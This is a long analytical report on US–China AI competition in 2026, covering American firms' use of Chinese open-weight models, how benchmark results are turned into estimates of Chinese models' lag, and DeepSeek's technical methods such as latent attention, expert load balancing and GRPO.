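Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, said in a November 2026 interview that Americans misunderstand what drives Chinese AI companies. "Chinese companies are born to make money," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If he is right, a Chinese company will pursue AGI, cheap chatbots or factory software depending on which it expects to be profitable.

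### Chinese models in American companies

Members of Congress have been more suspicious. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China, published a report about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They described the spread of these models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Their seven-month investigation looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which all gave the committees information.

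Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, calls Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). DoorDash approved and used several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, Cursor's parent company, first presented its Composer 2 model as comparable to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, and disclosed only later that it had started from Kimi, a Chinese model.

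The companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that using an American model through its developer's service can cost up to 30 times as much per token as using a Chinese one. The report doesn't give the cost of running a downloaded model on a company's own machines, which would be the fairer comparison for some users. On flexibility, Airbnb said it had much less freedom to adapt closed models.

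Nobody knows how common this is across the American economy. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen warned that such figures could greatly understate the total, since a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. But the true share could be lower, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and don't appear there either.

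The chairmen argued that Chinese models create security risks that ordinary checks might miss. Uren found this part of the report vague and pointed out that any AI system might have hidden flaws. DoorDash said it treats whatever the models produce as untrusted. Uren was more worried that Chinese models could be good enough, and enough cheaper, that American laboratories can't compete.

If Ding's theory is right, these companies are helping the United States. When Airbnb uses Qwen to answer its customers more cheaply, most of the productivity gain goes to the United States, and Alibaba may earn nothing. In this view, a country that adopts foreign technology quickly does better than one that insists on its own. The chairmen fear dependence for a different reason: Beijing could one day use its position as supplier to apply pressure. That would be hard to do with a model someone has already downloaded,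 because it keeps working whatever its developer decides, but the danger is greater for companies that depend on the next version.

Switching also seems fairly easy. Anysphere told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, had bought Anysphere in August, so Anysphere now has an American supplier in its own group. Most companies have no such supplier, and the chairmen found no American open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. They recommended a national programme that would use public computing power to build one, and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts. American companies have started to respond. Amazon released its first open-weight model around the beginning of December, and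 Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron series.

### Shares of use and shares of revenue

Figures for use and for spending give very different impressions of who is winning. OpenRouter and Vercel, another American service that passes requests to many models, have each published both figures side by side. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports Vercel's figures. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the average price paid per token for closed models to that for open-weight models, calculated from their shares of use and spending.

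| Service, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price relative to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, around late September | 60% | 26% | About 4 times |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | About 8 times |

Open-weight models had only 13 percent of Vercel's tokens in April, so customers switched to them quickly. But customers still spent most of their money on closed models, and Anthropic alone received 64 percent of spending on Vercel in August. Average prices also differ by less than the factor of 30 in the House report, which compares the extremes.

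These shares include American open-weight models. Walker estimates that Chinese models process about two-thirds of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, or about 40 percent of all tokens there. Other counts are much higher. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) put the Chinese share at nearly two-thirds in July. An outside tracker put it at 73 percent in the week to 3 December, against 19 percent for American laboratories, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). These counts can't all be measuring the same thing, so the exact share is uncertain, but Chinese models have a large part of the traffic in all of them.

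OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily and care a lot about price. The wider public mostly uses American models. The Lowy Institute found that American models had over 90 percent of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, and 81 percent of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026.

Revenue pays for further research. Axios describes a worrying future for American laboratories, in which cheap models handle most business tasks and customers pay for the best models only for hard problems. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to support enormous spending on data centres with revenue from the remaining 5 percent.

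So far, however, total spending has grown even as prices have fallen. Between early January and mid-November 2026, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold while spending rose 7.6-fold. American laboratories have also released cheaper models. The last 5 percent of requests could be worth a great deal if they include the hardest engineering and scientific work.

Chinese developers that give their models away earn nothing when someone else hosts them. Wei Sun, chief analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks open models may bring customers to their developers' cloud services and hardware, but is unsure how much lasting revenue will follow. Alibaba can wait for that revenue because it has a large cloud business, while smaller companies such as Moonshot have less other income to rely on.

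### If AI takes over research

The main reply to Ding is that AI may not resemble electricity. Electric motors changed factories over several decades, but they didn't design better motors. If AI systems come to do most AI research, as in Anthropic's argument for a growing lead, the most important use of AI will be in a few laboratories, long before the rest of the economy has adapted. The leading laboratory could later sell the results to every industry. A country could then have more robots in its factories and more AI in its hospitals and still fall behind. Chan granted part of this when he told Congress that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI.

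Someone who agrees with Ding can answer that automated research would still need chips, electricity and money, and that an economy that uses AI well would produce more of all three. China, for example, added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. But new power stations and higher productivity take years to affect what a laboratory can do. The sooner research becomes largely automated, the less time the benefits of wide use would have to build up. If research never becomes largely automated, Ding's history of earlier technologies is a much better guide.

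## How far behind Chinese models are, and how that is measured

Estimates made in 2026 put Chinese models from five weeks to eight months behind American ones. The estimate depends on the tests used as well as the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about two months behind on the tests its developer reported and eight months behind on the US government's. People who argue over whether a short lead can last tend to start from just one of these estimates.

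### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI compared the best US and Chinese models for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. The United States produced every frontier model in that period, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag stayed between four and 14 months.

The comparison uses a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A test hard enough for today's models would have been too hard for every 2023 model, so no single test can cover the whole period. Epoch therefore uses results from many tests to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

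For each day, Epoch does the following:

1. It takes the highest-scoring Chinese model released so far.
2. It finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal.
3. It counts the time between that date and the day in question.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed it when Epoch's data ended in December. By then the lag was about eight months and growing by a day each day. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

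A Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one, so its measured lag depends on whether you count from the American model just above it or the one just below. On scores that Epoch AI had published by September 2026, DeepSeek's R1 fell between OpenAI's o1, which was one month older, and the lower-scoring o1-mini, which was four months older. R1's lag was therefore one month counting from o1 and four months counting from o1-mini. Some analysts avoid this choice by drawing a smooth line through each country's best models, but that can hide a sudden change of pace.

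### What a gap in scores means

A lag in months doesn't tell you how different two models are to use. For that, the most helpful source is CAISI (2026), the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

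p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model has probability p of solving a task, its odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It then rescales them so that every 200 points multiply the odds by about three, and every 400 points by ten.

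OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12 to 14 times V4's (3 to the power 2.3 is 12.5, and 10 to the power 1.15 is 14). GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 60 percent of the time on a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten. On an easy task that V4 solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99 percent of the time, so the two models look almost equal.

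The method simplifies a model's ability to one number. A model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, so its overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets.

Leads stated as a percentage of a score are much less informative. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. That figure is a 39-point gap in Arena's vote-based ratings, divided by a rating of a little over 1,400. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the models would be no different, but the same lead would become more than 8 percent.

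Arena's points relate to odds in the same way as CAISI's, so a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That preference is real but small, and it is weak evidence about hard tasks, because many people ask questions that both models answer well and may then choose by style or length.

### The American tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It committed to the benchmarks before seeing any results, ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave each field equal weight. Overall, V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

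DeepSeek's choice of tests gave a different picture. On those, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek didn't go quite that far itself, and its technical report estimated a lag of three to six months. Seven of CAISI's nine tests show where the disagreement comes from:

| Test (percent solved) | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
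| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Mostly private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience, science problems | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
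| PUMaC 2024, a school mathematics contest | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |

V4 is far behind on the first three tests and within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the rest. It beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and PUMaC. A developer could truthfully report a two-month lag by leaving out the first three tests.

V4 may also have been the wrong model to represent China. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch gives a higher score to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier. Epoch's scores put K2.6 five to six months behind the American frontier and V4 more than eight months behind. CAISI's estimate of the lag looks about right for DeepSeek but is perhaps too long for China as a whole.

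CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so it was six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in hacking. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old.

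The drop in the measured lag from eight months in May to six in July may not reflect fast progress, because the July tests left out abstract puzzles, which V4 had done poorly on. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, below V4's 44 percent.

### Kimi K3, from July to December

Within hours of its announcement on 16 July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026). Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), scaling01 counted 30 wins for K3 over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5. All three American models were less than two months old.

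Axios reported that the American lead was gone based only on the Arena result, as Mowshowitz complained at the time. Moonshot's 35 tests were a broader basis for the claim, but still lopsided. By scaling01's count, 24 tested either vision or agentic work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps with software tools. None of the 35 tested hacking, very long documents or difficult mathematics without pictures. When Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

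The blogger then calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI range is based on K3's preliminary score of 155.5, which fell between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Epoch later raised K3's score to 157.3, which is still between those of the same two models.

The two indexes give different answers mostly because they contain different tests. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is especially good at those. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index, whereas Epoch estimates from the results how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

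These figures show how old the American models are that K3 has caught up with. Estimates of how long China will take to match today's best American model are usually longer. Using the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after a limited group of customers received it in April 2026. This estimate depends on the trend continuing and on an unofficial score for Mythos.

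A week after the launch, the American and British governments' testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran two main tests and reported scores without converting them into a lag in months. One of them, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

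The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished in six and seven. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would be harder to attack.

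The testers switched off part of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The public gets versions with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so the gap between the models might be smaller for an ordinary user with bad intentions than it was in the tests.

Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind overall and most likely six. He judged it closer in post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, and further behind in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. K3 was the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and he expected it would be a while before Moonshot could gain as much from size again.

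Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3, and more American models helped push K3 to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-September. Some of the fall may also reflect a change in the index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis switched to different tests after 1 September. On the old tests, the best open model was only three points behind the best closed one. When scores are that close, a model can drop several places without falling much further behind in ability.

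Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in early November. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on language models, used Artificial Analysis's scores to calculate that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). By then the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released in November. Its lead over other American models depended on how long it was allowed to think. At its maximum setting it was alone in first place, but one setting lower it tied with its main rivals, according to Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

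### Why estimates for the same model differ

DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind by CAISI's tests and 2.2 months behind by Artificial Analysis's index. The second figure comes from yaroslavvb's chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks over 300 open models. Of those that set a new open record, none had a shorter lag. The index doesn't always give Chinese models a shorter lag than other measures do. It put DeepSeek V3 nearly ten months behind in December 2024, while Epoch's scores imply roughly three to six.

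The measured gap probably depends most on whether developers can see the test questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a company can deliberately train on very similar ones. GLM-5.2 solved 75 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the scores were 42 and 78 percent. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were therefore about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about five times on the private one. The tests measure different kinds of programming, so exposure to the questions can't be the whole explanation. But Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

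There is now a market that helps them do this. Much of a model's later training happens in what developers call environments, practice tasks with automatic marking. An April 2026 essay in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, describes how the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and the companies that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Some environments closely resemble the tests in Artificial Analysis's index. A model trained on them may have real skills, but its index score will probably overstate how well it does other work. (Training on the answers of American models might have a similar effect.)

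Easy tests hide differences for another reason, shown in the arithmetic above for tasks that V4 solves 95 percent of the time. In CAISI's July results, five models, from GLM-5.2 to Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview, all scored between 95.5 and 97.7 percent on PUMaC 2024, a spread of little more than one of its 55 problems. On PortBench the same five ranged from 42 to 80. An index that includes many tests like PUMaC will make every recent model look similar. SemiAnalysis deals with this by comparing models period by period and setting the best score of each period to 100.

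A model's score also depends on how much it may write before it answers. CAISI limited the tokens each model could use, with a budget of one million for each PortBench task, and weighted them by type. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, which typically meant far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used on similar tests, according to Mowshowitz. Unlimited effort shows what a model can do when cost and time don't matter, while a budget favours efficient models and is closer to what a paying customer experiences. Prompts also affect scores. CAISI needed a prompt supplied by Z.ai to get the best mathematics results from GLM-5.2, and its results were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

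The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It grows by a day for every day that a country releases nothing, then drops suddenly when the country releases a new model. K3 came out just before Opus 5, so a measurement on 17 July was about as favourable to China as it could be. Release dates can also distort the comparison because laboratories hold finished models for different lengths of time. Safety testing is more thorough in America, and scaling01 guesses that this might make the true lag a month longer than release dates suggest.

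Outsiders can score only the models that companies let them test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before customers did. American laboratories have since withheld stronger models, so the published lag is shorter than the real one unless Chinese laboratories are withholding equally good models.

### Three comparisons that get mixed up

The Tom's Hardware headline is about China, but its four-month figure comes from Mozilla's comparison of open and closed models, regardless of country. How far behind Chinese models are is a separate question, though the answer is now similar.

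Mozilla used results from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. Closed models had reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and Mozilla calculated that open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones from January to May 2026, with an average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its earlier estimate, based on data up to October 2025, was three months.

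Open models were three months behind when Chinese models were seven months behind, even though most leading Chinese models are open. One reason is that Western companies made the best open models in 2023 and much of 2024, so China was behind those as well. Another is that Epoch used a more generous rule for open models. It resampled its test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the open-model lag for early 2026 would have been six months instead of four.

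Including closed Chinese models makes little difference to the result, at least where Epoch has scores for both open and closed models. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, the same as the open Qwen3 model the company had released two months earlier.

China leads the West in open models, though this comparison gets less attention. In mid-July 2026, the highest-scoring Western open model in Epoch's data appears to have been Inkling-Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, at 150.2. A Chinese model had reached that level three months earlier. K3 scored 7 points above Inkling-Small and 5 points below Claude Fable 5, the American leader. In December, Raschka found that Amazon's new open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

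The gap may be larger than any of these for someone who wants to run a model on their own machines. The published lags are for full-size models running on data-centre hardware. K3's files are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

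### Narrowing, steady or widening

The simplest way to look for a trend is to measure how long China took to match each American model that set a new record. The table does this with Epoch's scores, starting from the first reasoning models in September 2024.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
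| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
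| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |

The first five lags average six and a half months, and so do the last five. The lag falls from more than nine months to five if the comparison starts at o3, but hardly changes if it starts at o1-mini. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, enough to move a single lag by several months. The table also leaves out records that China had not yet matched. GPT-5.4 Pro was still unmatched on 1 September, almost six months after its release, so the recent average will probably rise a little.

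Other measurements do show that the gap has narrowed somewhat since 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, its estimate had been six to ten months. Artificial Analysis's index showed a bigger fall, from nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months in the first half of 2026.

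Some people have extended such trends until the gap disappears. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did so in a June 2026 post in *Prediction*, partly to show how fragile the exercise is. The extended trend on Artificial Analysis's index reached zero on 3 December. But coding accounted for most of the narrowing, and the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On that same 3 December, the best open model was still 93 days behind.

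Mozilla's figures can be used to make the same sort of forecast. The length of the tasks that models can manage was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in the summer of 2027. That could happen, but the rates come from a short period in which Chinese companies released several unusually large models. On Artificial Analysis's scores, the lag has if anything grown since the summer, from about a month and a half for K3 to three months for K3.1 Pro, although the index changed in between.

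The evidence fits a lag that has varied between about four and eight months since 2024, apart from brief extremes, and was in the lower half of that range for much of 2026. The measured lag is shorter on tests that reward coding and agent skills, and longer on private tests. None of this evidence suggests that, at the end of 2026, China was about to take the lead or was falling too far behind to catch up.

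The gap in ability has been less stable. At the end of July 2025, the best American model was under 3 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese one. By the end of April 2026 it was almost 11 points ahead, even though the lag was no longer than it had been the previous autumn. K3 then cut the lead to about 5 points. Epoch calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag therefore means a gap of 7 points at the newer pace, up from 3 at the older one. Chinese laboratories have had to improve more than twice as fast as before to keep the lag the same.

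## Who originates ideas and who adopts them

To answer Hassabis's question about whether Chinese laboratories can innovate beyond the frontier, one has to examine what individual methods took from earlier work and what other developers later did with them. Benchmark scores can't settle it. The answer also depends on how big a step counts as an invention, and people who argue about China often use different thresholds.

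### Adopting, extending and originating

A developer adopts a technique when it uses a published method more or less as described. It extends a technique when it changes the method to work better, cost less or work in much larger models. It originates a technique when it produces a new method or finding that changes what other researchers in the field work on.

Adoption is easier to check than extension or origination, because technical reports usually cite the papers they draw on. A developer can demonstrate an extension by training the same model with the old and new methods and getting a better result, or the same result at lower cost. Developers choose their own comparisons, so the evidence is more convincing when other laboratories use the new version in their own models. The test for origination is whether competitors changed their practice afterwards and would not have done so anyway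 within a few months, though nobody can be certain about the second part.

Nearly all methods have predecessors, so having them is a poor test of originality. By that test, Google's Transformer would be an extension too, because it relied on attention, which other researchers had added to translation software three years earlier. A fair comparison has to judge Western and Chinese ideas by the same standard, though it is easy to judge Western ones by their effects and Chinese ones by what they built on.

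These grades describe influence and are a poor guide to difficulty. Getting a method to work in a trillion-parameter model can be harder than thinking of it.

### The Western ideas that redirected the field

The clearest cases of origination in language models are the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, and all came from Western companies.

Google's researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and within a few years almost every laboratory that worked on language had switched to it. A Transformer compares each token with the tokens before it and uses the results to weight the information it takes from them. Most earlier language models read a text one word after another, which made training slow. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. DeepSeek changed many parts of the design for its V3 model, but according to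 the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the basic architecture is still a Transformer.

OpenAI researchers published scaling laws in 2020 showing that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, training data and compute increase. A company could then train some small models, extend the curve and estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it. This made very expensive training runs easier to justify, and large laboratories in the United States and China have since used such curves in their planning.

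The most recent of the three is the reasoning model. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning and as it let the model think for longer. This gave laboratories another way to use compute to improve their models, and by spring 2025 Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba had their own reasoning models.

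Hassabis is right that no Chinese laboratory has published anything as influential as the Transformer, but this is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories can't do such work. The sample is only three ideas in seven years, all from Google and OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral arguably haven't changed the field as much either. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, after two of the three ideas had appeared.

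### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in its V2 model in 2024 to reduce the memory used by the key-value cache. A language model writes one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The model stores these in the cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the length of the text.

DeepSeek-V3's settings show how large this cache can get. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step that can each pick up different patterns. With standard attention, every head would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value, so each token would need 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, the cache for a 128,000-token text would take up about 510 gigabytes, more than six of the 80-gigabyte chips DeepSeek used for training could hold.

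Google researchers had already proposed two ways to shrink the cache. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all heads share one key and value, which would cut V3's 32,768 numbers to 256. Grouped-query attention, from 2023, gives each group of heads its own shared key and value, which would take 2,048 numbers with eight groups. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) notes that both methods make the model somewhat worse because they remove parameters.

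DeepSeek compresses the keys and values instead of sharing them:

1. The model multiplies the token's internal representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix that reduces it to 512 numbers.
2. It stores only those 512 numbers.
3. When a later token needs them, other learned matrices expand the 512 numbers into a separate key and value for each of the 128 heads.
4. It stores another 64 numbers, shared by all heads, that carry information about the token's position in the text.

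That makes 576 numbers for each token in each layer, 57 times fewer than standard attention. The 128,000-token text now needs about 9 gigabytes. The model learns the matrices during training, so it also learns which information to keep.

The model can avoid most of the slow work of expanding the stored numbers for every earlier token. If q is a query, c the compressed numbers and W the matrix that expands them into a key, then q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c. The model can therefore transform the new query once and compare it directly with the compressed numbers. This shortcut is also the reason for the separate 64 numbers. Models usually record position by rotating each key through an angle that depends on the token's position, and with a different rotation for each token, the model could no longer transform the query just once.

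Latent attention is an extension by the tests above. Earlier Western work supplied the attention mechanism and the aim of shrinking the cache, and DeepSeek contributed a way to compress keys and values jointly while still giving each head its own. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) credits latent attention with better performance than standard attention and a far smaller cache. DeepSeek's own report on V3 describes the performance as only comparable.

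Other developers have adopted latent attention, a Chinese design. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, and Mistral, Europe's main developer, used it in Mistral Large 3. *Towards Economical Inference* offers a way to convert existing models to latent attention without retraining them from scratch.

DeepSeek's later sparse attention, which Z.ai adopted, also extends earlier work. OpenAI researchers published a sparse version in 2019 that used fixed patterns to decide which tokens to compare, whereas DeepSeek trained its model to select the tokens.

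### Sharing the work among experts

Google researchers developed the versions of the mixture-of-experts design that most later work started from, in which a small router chooses which parts of the model, called experts, process each token. DeepSeek split the experts into smaller ones and added a shared expert that processes every token. In each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek's V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, in addition to the shared one. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

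Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the rest undertrained and their chips idle. The usual remedy was a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty interferes with learning to predict text, which makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the bonus goes down slightly for overused experts and up for underused ones.

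DeepSeek tested this on two versions of a model with 229 billion parameters. The new method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5 percent, but slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In smaller experiments, which DeepSeek also published, a penalty applied across a whole batch of texts worked just as well as the bonus, so most of the gain probably came from no longer forcing each text to use the experts evenly.

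By 2026, fine-grained experts had become part of the most common design for large mixture-of-experts models, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper groups DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 under this design, although they differ in their use of a shared expert and in how they balance load across experts. All three models are Chinese. American companies rarely disclose enough about their best models to show whether they use this design too.

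A single model usually combines borrowed and new work. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, an objective that researchers at Meta had proposed, and was the first to demonstrate training with eight-bit numbers in a model of that size.

### Grading answers against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is probably DeepSeek's most widely used contribution to training. The company published it in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024 and credits one of its researchers, Junxiao Song, with proposing it.

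Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding its answers and adjusting its parameters to make good answers more likely. Judging whether an answer was good requires comparing its reward with the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model, called the value model, to predict the expected reward. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it needs a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because language models often receive a reward only at the end of a long answer.

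GRPO does without the value model. It has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the expectation. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

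DeepSeek kept two safeguards already common with PPO. One limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer, and the other penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

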